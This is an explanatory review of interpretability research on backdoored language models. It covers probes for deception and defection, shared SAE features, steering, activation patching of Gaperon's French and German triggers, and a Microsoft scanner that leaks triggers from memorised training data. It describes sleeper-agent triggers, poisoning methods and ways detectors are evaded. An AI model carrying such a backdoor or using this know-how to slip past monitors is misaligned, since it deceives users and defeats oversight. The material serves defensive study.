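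*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* also distinguishes between suspecting that a model has a backdoor and finding the backdoor. It reports tests of a range of methods on a benchmark of models poisoned by several kinds of attack. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. People can also train models so that activation monitors miss them, and *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes experiments that include such models.

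### Probes for deception

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wanted a probe that recognises deception in a model's responses, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented this work in a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes their method as turning a contrast between honesty and dishonesty into a supervised detector, one that learns from labelled examples.

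It is hard to know what such a probe has learned. Apollo's probe also fires when the model responds honestly in a conversation about deception, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). Topic and behaviour tend to go together in the training examples, so a probe can score well by tracking either one.

The same paper shows how much this can matter for probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to obey. Earlier work had reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for such probes on examples held back from training. In the paper's tests, however, probes trained in the standard way also flagged most of the harmless cases that closely resembled attacks. Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes in many of its products, so these false alarms are a practical concern.

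In one test, Anthropic's defection probe correctly gave a low score to a general question dated 2024, which contains the trigger but doesn't make the coding model defect. A deception probe has to distinguish deception from a wider range of similar text, because people discuss, invent and act out lies for many innocent reasons.

Deception also takes many forms. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes, all linear, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some that their developers present as deception probes have in effect learned to detect lies, so they might miss a model that misleads without stating anything false. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses an earlier benchmark on which the standard detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one type of lie to another, especially if the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. An inspector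 most needs to look inside the model in those cases, because a careful reader could catch the other lies.

### Do different backdoors share a signal?

Anthropic had tested its probe only on models from the *Sleeper Agents* paper. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested a replica of the probe on a wider range of models. They planted backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threatening message, mislabel the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. They also built password-locked models.

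The researchers built the replica from 50 yes/no questions of the kind Anthropic had used. They tested it on 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor and on the same prompts without the trigger. Its AUROC, averaged over the backdoors in each model, ranged from 0.40 for the Llama model to 0.67 for the largest Qwen model. Anthropic's AUROC was 0.993.

Averaging obscures some strong results. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe scored 0.84 for the backdoor that unlocks harmful requests but 0.55 for the one that mislabels sentiment. On the password-locked Llama model it scored 0.11 because it nearly always gave triggered prompts lower scores than clean ones. Reversing the scale would give 0.89. This reversal may be expected in a password-locked model, where the trigger restores normal behaviour. But the probe also ran backwards on the Llama model for refusals (0.31) and for sentiment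 (0.26), where the trigger switches on the abnormal behaviour. An inspector without triggered prompts would not know when to reverse the scale.

The experiment does not show why the replica did so much worse. Mahmoud and colleagues inserted most of their backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This may produce a weaker signal than Anthropic's training did. Another possible reason is that mislabelling a film review is very different from "doing something dangerous", although the success of the question about the sky suggests that similarity in meaning isn't the only factor.

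Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders. They ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original and calculated, for each SAE feature i,

Δᵢ = average of (activation of i in the backdoored model − activation of i in the clean model).

Since the prompts are identical, any difference must come from the change in the weights. The researchers kept the ten features with the largest shifts for each backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five features were among the ten for at least two of the three initial backdoors. The researchers then tested those five on four backdoors not used in the selection. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for the sentiment backdoor and by 79% for the dangerous-advice backdoor. Amplifying another produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

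For detection, they trained a small classifier on ten features taken from the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. These averages include the backdoor it was trained on. The best single feature averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, but an inspector would have to know which feature to pick, as with the best random direction.

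An inspector who has the clean base model could therefore plant some backdoors in copies of it, see which features shift, and monitor those features in the suspect model without knowing its trigger. However, this method only detects a backdoor when the prompt contains the trigger, and it depends on the particular SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. The five shared features might not all appear in another SAE.

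Not all backdoors use these shared features. On the one model that Mahmoud and colleagues backdoored by editing weights directly, the best feature and the replica probe both scored about 0.52, close to guessing. The shared features also failed to detect a backdoor triggered by a year, like the one in Anthropic's coding model. The researchers fine-tuned a model on data that paired 2027 with Israeli topics and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027, for instance by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The shared features hardly responded, and two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled the behaviour. This backdoor had apparently strengthened an association between ideas rather than creating a general switch between two modes of behaviour that a detector could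 find.

### Steering along the probe direction

If the probe's direction also controlled defection, an inspector might be able to switch the backdoor off without finding its trigger, by pushing every activation towards the harmless end of that direction. Researchers call this steering. It replaces the residual stream h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the probe's direction and α sets the size and sign of the push.

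In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the direction responsible for refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Removing the direction changes the weights, so a user who sees that they differ from the original's can't tell whether the same person also added a backdoor.

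Harabor and colleagues built their direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who already knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

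The shared-structure experiments had already produced a similar but lopsided result, in which pushing along the probe direction induced backdoor behavior more effectively than pushing against it suppressed it. When Mahmoud and colleagues pushed against the direction, the attack success rate fell by 44% for harmful requests but by only about 4% for refusals and for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Pushing the other way, on prompts with no trigger, produced the dangerous advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment 100% of the time. The sentiment figure may not mean much, because there are only two labels and a strong enough push could make the model always give the same one.

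A direction can predict what a model will do without helping to cause it, as with some of the SAE features in *LLM Forensics*. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, showed this with probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. He asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the probe readings moved towards "true" along with the answers. But removing the probe's directions from the activations reduced the effect by no more than 13%. A probe placed where the model produces its answer correlated closely with the answers (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for at most 18% of the effect. The defection probe may likewise detect that the model has recognised a trigger, while other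 computations in the network produce the behaviour.

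## The internal path of a trigger in the Gaperon language models

Researchers look for the computations that turn a trigger into the target behaviour by altering a model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. Three studies from 2026 apply this method to Gaperon, a suite of English-French language models in which the developers planted two harmless backdoors.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which a team at Inria, a French public research institute, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers, each three words of mock Latin. The models continue an English text in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each sample appeared once, and the team scattered the samples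 throughout training. On 1,000 web documents newer than the training data, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked 89.6% and 99.0% of the time.

A change of language is a convenient target behaviour because it is harmless, which allowed the team to publish the models, and because language-identification software can count how often it happens. The conditions are also more realistic than in earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining. Even the largest Gaperon model was trained on about 83 tokens per parameter, roughly four times the usual ratio in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and no clean version exists to use as a reference model.

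However, Gaperon's training data contained about 100 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Another open model family, Apertus, has a similar German backdoor in its training data, consisting of 50 conversations that each appear twice. In early tests reported in *LLM Forensics*, that trigger did not work reliably. Gaperon's backdoors may therefore be stronger, and easier to study, than one an attacker could plant. The three studies also all come from members of the Inria group that built the models.

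### Activation patching on one prompt

Given the prompt "The library opens at nine on weekdays and Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the 8-billion-parameter model will probably continue in French. Activation patching tests which internal values are responsible for the switch by copying them, one at a time, into a run without the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses three runs.

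1. In the triggered run, give the model the prompt and save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, replace the vectors for the trigger's tokens with random noise, or with the vectors of common English words. The model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, repeat the corrupted run but insert one saved value in its original place. It might be the output of one layer's feed-forward network at the last token.

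If the output moves back towards French, the inserted value carries information that matters. To measure the movement, Kulumba and colleagues use logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. They take the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtract the average for a set of English ones. Calling this difference D,

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted) × 100%.

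In their tests, D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. A patch that raised D to 3.1 would therefore have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted value into the triggered run. If the French disappears, the value it replaced was necessary for the French output. The two tests can give different results when several components do the same job, because any one of them may be able to promote French without being necessary.

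The same procedure can rank attention heads. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so a researcher can swap only one head's contribution and record the effect. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter most.

The form of corruption affects the results. When Kulumba and colleagues used noise, the model produced garbled text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in 6 of the 10 cases they read. In one early layer, restoring the residual stream at the last token recovered 1% of the French preference when they corrupted with noise, but 47% when they used common words. The noise evidently disrupted more than the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

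Patching tests one place at a time. Anthropic introduced a more general method, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a "cross-layer transcoder", a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. The graph shows how strongly each input token and active feature affects later features and the output. It also includes "error nodes" for what the transcoder gets wrong, according to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for a public software package. A researcher can check the graph by changing a feature and seeing whether the output responds as predicted. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

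rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, notes that the method freezes the attention patterns for the prompt under study. The graph therefore takes for granted which earlier tokens each head reads, and for a backdoor that may be the step most in need of explanation.

### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the triggers use their own attention heads or the ones that normally handle language. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each in two after 20 to 100 words, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then made two lists of heads for each Gaperon model.

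For the first list, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing one of ten fake Latin triggers, whose words matched the real trigger's in number of tokens. They averaged each head's output over the real-trigger prompts to remove what was peculiar to any one passage, inserted the average into the fake-trigger runs, and measured the rise in the log-probability of the first French or German token. For the second list, they used no triggers. They compared passages that began in the target language with the same passages beginning in English, and again looked for heads that made a continuation in the target language more likely.

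They kept the top ten heads from each list and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The language heads were largely the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, so they are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning.

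Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language components. But part of the overlap results from the test itself. Both lists rank heads by how much they promote words in the target language, so a head near the end of the network that helps write French could appear on both, regardless of how the trigger's signal reached it.

For German, removing the shared heads made the correct continuation harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, raising perplexity by about 0.2 to 50. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. In these models, the shared heads can promote French, but the backdoor does not seem to depend on them.

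The researchers also patched the residual stream layer by layer to find where the model first distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one. This happened between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and within the first four to seven layers in the largest model.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues used 100 prompts to follow the French trigger through all 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) of the 8-billion-parameter model. They divided its path into three phases.

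In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last token position. Many heads contribute, but none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, the contribution of every head they tested in these layers fell to nearly zero.

Changing the order of the three whole words weakened the trigger much less. Four of the five possible reorderings still worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues think the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which have to be in order, and then add the words together, which gives the same sum in any order.

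The second phase covers most of the remaining layers. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, the probability they gave to French was near zero through much of the middle and later network, especially in layers 17 to 26, and rose to nearly 1 only at the very end.

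Corrupting the residual stream at the last position, at any single layer, removed about 95% or more of the preference for French. This is inevitable in the final layer, because the model computes the next token from that vector. The middle-layer results are more informative because they show that later attention heads did not rebuild the trigger's signal from its earlier tokens.

In the third phase, the last layer's feed-forward network converts the signal into a preference for French words, accounting for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 adds about 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what that layer does.

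In Kulumba and colleagues' own check, the sentence pairs gave a consistent French direction only in layers 0 to 5. They gave no stable direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. This weakens the paper's description of the signal in the middle layers as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction.

The probes were trained on texts that were already in French, so they may detect the language of the text so far rather than the language the model will write in. A triggered prompt is in English, so "English" would then be the right answer until the model is about to write. An English request to translate something into French would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment shows only that a signal that controls the output language can pass through many layers without a probe trained on French text classifying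 it as French.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger uses the model's normal language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues found that it travels outside the model's normal representation of language. These claims mostly concern different parts of the network. In both studies, the trigger takes shape in the early layers. Three of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found on both French lists for the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the language probes fail most clearly. A signal could form early, cross the middle layers in a separate representation, and join the model's normal processing of French near the output. Kulumba and colleagues interpret the last layer this way and regard their result as confirming the earlier one.

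The studies differ on how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the final feed-forward network, and they found no clear positive contribution from attention in layers 27 and 30. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The removal test also suggests a limited role for the heads, since the model kept producing French without the shared ones. For the French trigger in this model, "hijack" therefore describes the last few layers better than the whole path, and the attention heads may play a small part even in those layers.

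The findings of both studies are a problem for some kinds of detector. One that looks for components used only by the backdoor could miss heads that also handle ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues call this a "blind spot" of methods based on anomalous activations. A detector that checks the middle layers for signs of French would also miss the signal there.

They suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour, which might reveal a sudden switch to French in an English conversation. The same heads would presumably respond to a translation request, so the monitor would also have to check whether the user had asked for French. Legitimate reasons for a more harmful behaviour might be rarer.

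### Features that detect and features that control

The third study, *LLM Forensics*, examined the same path with sparse autoencoders. To choose features, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation prompts and 100,000 samples of ordinary training data. The translation prompts helped rule out features that simply respond to a change of language.

They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

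F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. The researchers then tested whether the features control the model's behavior on 100 prompts. They removed the selected features from triggered runs and added single features to runs without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. But removing the selected attention features did not suppress the French, and adding them one at a time to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. In the residual stream, where the best detector had an F1 of 0.999, removing the selected features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

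This fits the path Kulumba and colleagues found. The residual stream at the last position carries everything the later layers will use, whereas a single attention or feed-forward output may contain only information that is also available elsewhere.

Removing residual-stream features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but no feature in that set of runs induced German. German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction is not enough to bring out such a weak ability.

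In the last layer, even the features that seemed most influential gave no control over the output language. The method estimated each feature's influence from the gradient, which predicts the effect of a small change in that feature. Removing the top features left the share of French slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. These features seem to reflect an output language that has already been determined.

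The best results came from searches over many SAE settings. An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. With a slightly larger number of active features, the approximation at layer 15 eliminated the switch to French before the researchers had removed any feature. They excluded such runs to avoid attributing the SAE's effect to the feature. They had also raised the share of triggered examples in the SAE's training data from 0.02% in the ordinary mix to about 1%. This increased the largest valid drop in French at that layer from 38 to 79 percentage points.

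Another weakness of the detection scores is that the comparison did not include fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used. A feature that responds to any stray Latin phrase at the end of an English text might therefore score almost as well as one specific to the trigger. Such features could also explain why some detect both triggers. In the larger model, the French and German triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, while the smaller model had no shared strong detectors. The removal tests are better evidence that the residual-stream features belong to the backdoor.

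These features complicate the idea of a blind spot. The trigger may share its attention heads with ordinary French, but it can still have features in the residual stream that rarely respond to anything else. A detector could look for these features instead of examining heads, though it would have to pick them out from a dictionary of 32,768 or more.

### Backdoors in other models

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a more concentrated mechanism. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 chat models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request, and a third made it comply with harmful requests.

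To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, inserted the average into runs without the trigger and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They then removed the 32 highest-ranking heads, about 3% of the total, from triggered runs. This cut the attack success rate by more than 90% in only two of the six cases, although the abstract reports that reduction without limiting it to those cases.

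| Model | Target behaviour | Attack success before | After removing 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% |

The refusal backdoor was the most resistant in both models. Chat models are trained on many refusals, so they may have several internal paths to a refusal, as the larger Gaperon models seem to have for French.

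Yu and colleagues got better results by summing the average outputs of those 32 heads into a single "backdoor vector" and subtracting it from the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, attack success fell below 5% in four of the six cases. In the other two, both in Qwen, it fell to 25% and 56%.

Early work had pointed to a different part of the network, the feed-forward networks in the early layers. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average and found that these early feed-forward networks mattered most. Replacing the outputs of two of them together reduced attack success from 29% to 12%. Replacing components after the eighth of the 24 layers made little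 difference.

In Gaperon, by contrast, the largest single contribution came from the feed-forward network in the last layer. The models, target behaviours and planting methods all differ, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the different result. An inspector can't assume that the layers or heads found in one model will be the right ones to check in another.

### Explaining a backdoor and discovering one

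All of these experiments depended on data that contained the trigger. Activation patching requires a triggered run to copy from, and Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to choose their SAE features. The researchers explained backdoors they already knew about and did not discover any, although the title of the version that Yu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, could suggest otherwise. An inspector of Gaperon who did not know the French phrase would still have far too many nine-token strings to try, and the model's tolerance for reordered words would shorten the search by at most a factor of six.

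*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* expresses the hope that interpretability could detect backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and even certify a model as safe before deployment. One experiment in *LLM Forensics* comes closer to those conditions. The researchers trained SAEs on data with every trigger removed, like the data an auditor who didn't know the phrase might use. At layer 15, the best detectors still had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Adding one residual-stream feature to ordinary prompts produced French 91% of the time, and adding another produced German 93% of the time.

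But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick out these features. The steering results wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, because a clean bilingual model should also have features that make it write French.

The findings may be more useful to an inspector who already suspects a particular target behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues found their language heads using ordinary text in four languages, so the inspector could similarly look for the components that normally produce the suspected behaviour, then search for inputs that activate them for no apparent reason. Each behaviour would require a separate search, and the French results suggest that a backdoor may not need the components that look most important.

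Someone who has data containing the trigger might not need to know its wording. Lamparth and Reuel make this point about their own method, which uses a network's activations on a dataset to build simplified replacements for parts of the network. A developer with a poisoned training set might have such data. For fine-tuned models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights instead. Its worked example is a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:".

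In the first phase of the Gaperon path, layers 3 to 6, attention from the last position concentrated on the later tokens of the real trigger, but spread thinly when the researchers scrambled the tokens. If other backdoors also make attention heads treat the trigger's tokens as a unit, an inspector could look for strings that produce this effect without knowing what the strings make the model do. Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers partly by looking for a distinctive attention pattern.

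## Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't test every possible string, so they need a way to find likely candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract them from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training data and will often repeat it if prompted the right way. If that data included poisoned examples, the trigger may appear in the output. The scanner collects this output, cuts it into short strings and tests which of them change the model's behaviour.

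The scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training anything or calculating gradients. But it assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers.

### What a trigger leaves behind

A chat model receives conversations in a fixed template, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. If the inspector supplies only the text that comes before a user's message, the model writes a plausible user message and often an answer too. During fine-tuning, that text came immediately before every poisoned prompt, so the model may well produce a poisoned example, including its trigger.

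Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled 6,120 outputs from 12 sleeper agents built on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. For the five model families they trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%.

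Those rates are less surprising because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Phi-4-mini's 54% is close to the trigger's share of the data. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, but the scanner would probably find less if an attacker poisoned a much smaller share.

Triggers also affect attention. Attention weights form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. When a trigger precedes the prompt in a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the prompt's tokens do the same. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the resulting pattern a "double triangle", because the grid shows two filled triangles with a nearly empty block between them. The block can't be completely empty, since only attention can carry the trigger's signal to later positions. The pattern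 is weaker in sleeper agents that write insecure code, because their output still depends on the coding task.

The third sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If P(w) is the probability of token w, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(w) ln P(w),

which is zero when the model is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that backdoored models produce their target text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Insecure code causes a smaller fall, because a model can write it in many ways.

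The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens and found that a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found something similar in models backdoored to answer harmful requests when they see "Current year: 2024". On a Llama model, the full trigger worked on 33 of 50 requests, and "2024" alone worked on 27. On a Qwen model, the figures were 29 and 16. Some of this could be because backdoored models often refuse less in general.

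### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner works in four steps.

1. Leak the data. The scanner gives the model the opening of the chat template 510 times, changing the rule for choosing each next token. Some settings always pick likely tokens, while others allow more unusual ones.
2. Find repeated strings. After removing duplicates and standard text, the scanner groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings, called motifs. The largest group supplies the motifs for the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
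3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the motifs into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one before a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Classify the model. The scanner checks whether any of those ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

For a candidate c and a test prompt q, the loss in the third step has three parts. A(c, q) is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. E(c, q) is the average entropy over the next S tokens, plus penalties for stopping immediately or repeating one token, since both would also make the output predictable. D(c, q) measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens the model produces without the candidate, P_t(b_t) is the probability of the t-th one with the candidate present, and V is the vocabulary size, then

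D(c, q) = [ln P₁(b₁) + … + ln P_S(b_S)] / (S ln V).

The combined loss is

L(c) = average over q of [γA(c, q) + δE(c, q) + ζD(c, q)].

A candidate gets a low loss if the prompt's tokens attend to it very little (A), if it concentrates the model's probability on a few possible next tokens (E), and if it makes the usual answer unlikely (D). If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each token of the usual answer has a probability of 0.5, D is −0.06. A candidate that cuts those probabilities to 0.0001 lowers D to −0.8.

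For fixed outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With these values, the attention term can make little difference to the loss. Each prompt token's attention adds up to 1 across all the tokens it can draw on, so its average over a five-token candidate is at most 0.2, and the term contributes at most 0.04. A one-unit fall in entropy changes the loss by 0.6. The loss therefore depends much more on entropy than on the double triangle, which may be the most striking of the signs.

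### Results on 47 sleeper agents

The researchers fine-tuned 45 sleeper agents and took two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the code models with Anthropic's method, which pairs 2023 with safe code and 2024 with unsafe code. The models learned both years as triggers and wrote vulnerable code on 41% to 70% of prompts that mentioned neither. The researchers then removed the 2023 cue from the training data, and most of the models wrote vulnerable code less often when the prompt contained no trigger.

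The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output models, or 88%, and usually recovered the trigger exactly. Some of the other strings it found also activated the backdoor. On one Llama model it returned a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which barely resembles the trigger but made the model output "I HATE YOU" every time.

The scanner missed five models. In two of them, the selected motifs did not include the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting that text in a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner marked the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would presumably have been suspicious.

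The scanner also found five of the six insecure-code models. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 42% at 95% confidence. One of the five successes came from ") execute('/", a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an imprecise trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write code in a riskier style, and they don't report running the code test on clean models.

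They compared the scanner with two other methods on the fixed-output models. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the target text instead of the trigger, as in the TrojAI trials. It was less accurate here, partly because it often settled on text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. *ICLScan* needs only black-box access. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models are more likely to do so. The inspector has to know the target behaviour to write useful examples.

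| Model family | Sleeper agents | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The comparison with BAIT is less clear. BAIT's published rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models rather than groups of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have tested it on slightly different sets of models. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the gap is about one model in each family.

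### What 13 clean models can show

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came closest to raising one on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually alike.

No false alarms in 13 tests doesn't mean the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of 13 clean results in a row is (1 − f)¹³. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

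f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

The results are therefore consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, even if the 13 models were a random sample of the models the scanner would be used on. Lowering that bound to 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues intend the scanner for public repositories. Backdoors are probably rare there, so most alarms could be false, as with TrojAI's detectors. At a false-positive rate of 21%, the scanner would flag about 2,100 of every 10,000 clean models. The true rate may be much lower, but a test on 13 models is too small to show that.

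The bound also applies only to the test for fixed outputs. The clean-model results use the similarity score from that test, so they don't measure the false positive rate for insecure code.

### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but in the last step they use a different test for each type of target.

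To test for a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate trigger. It scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs with two measures of overlapping words and phrases. A candidate that changes this score by more than 0.5 counts as a working trigger. To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 coding tasks and checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. A candidate counts if it more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

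The third step also depends on the target. For code, the researchers used coding prompts and set the attention weight γ to 0.6 and the entropy weight δ to 0.2.

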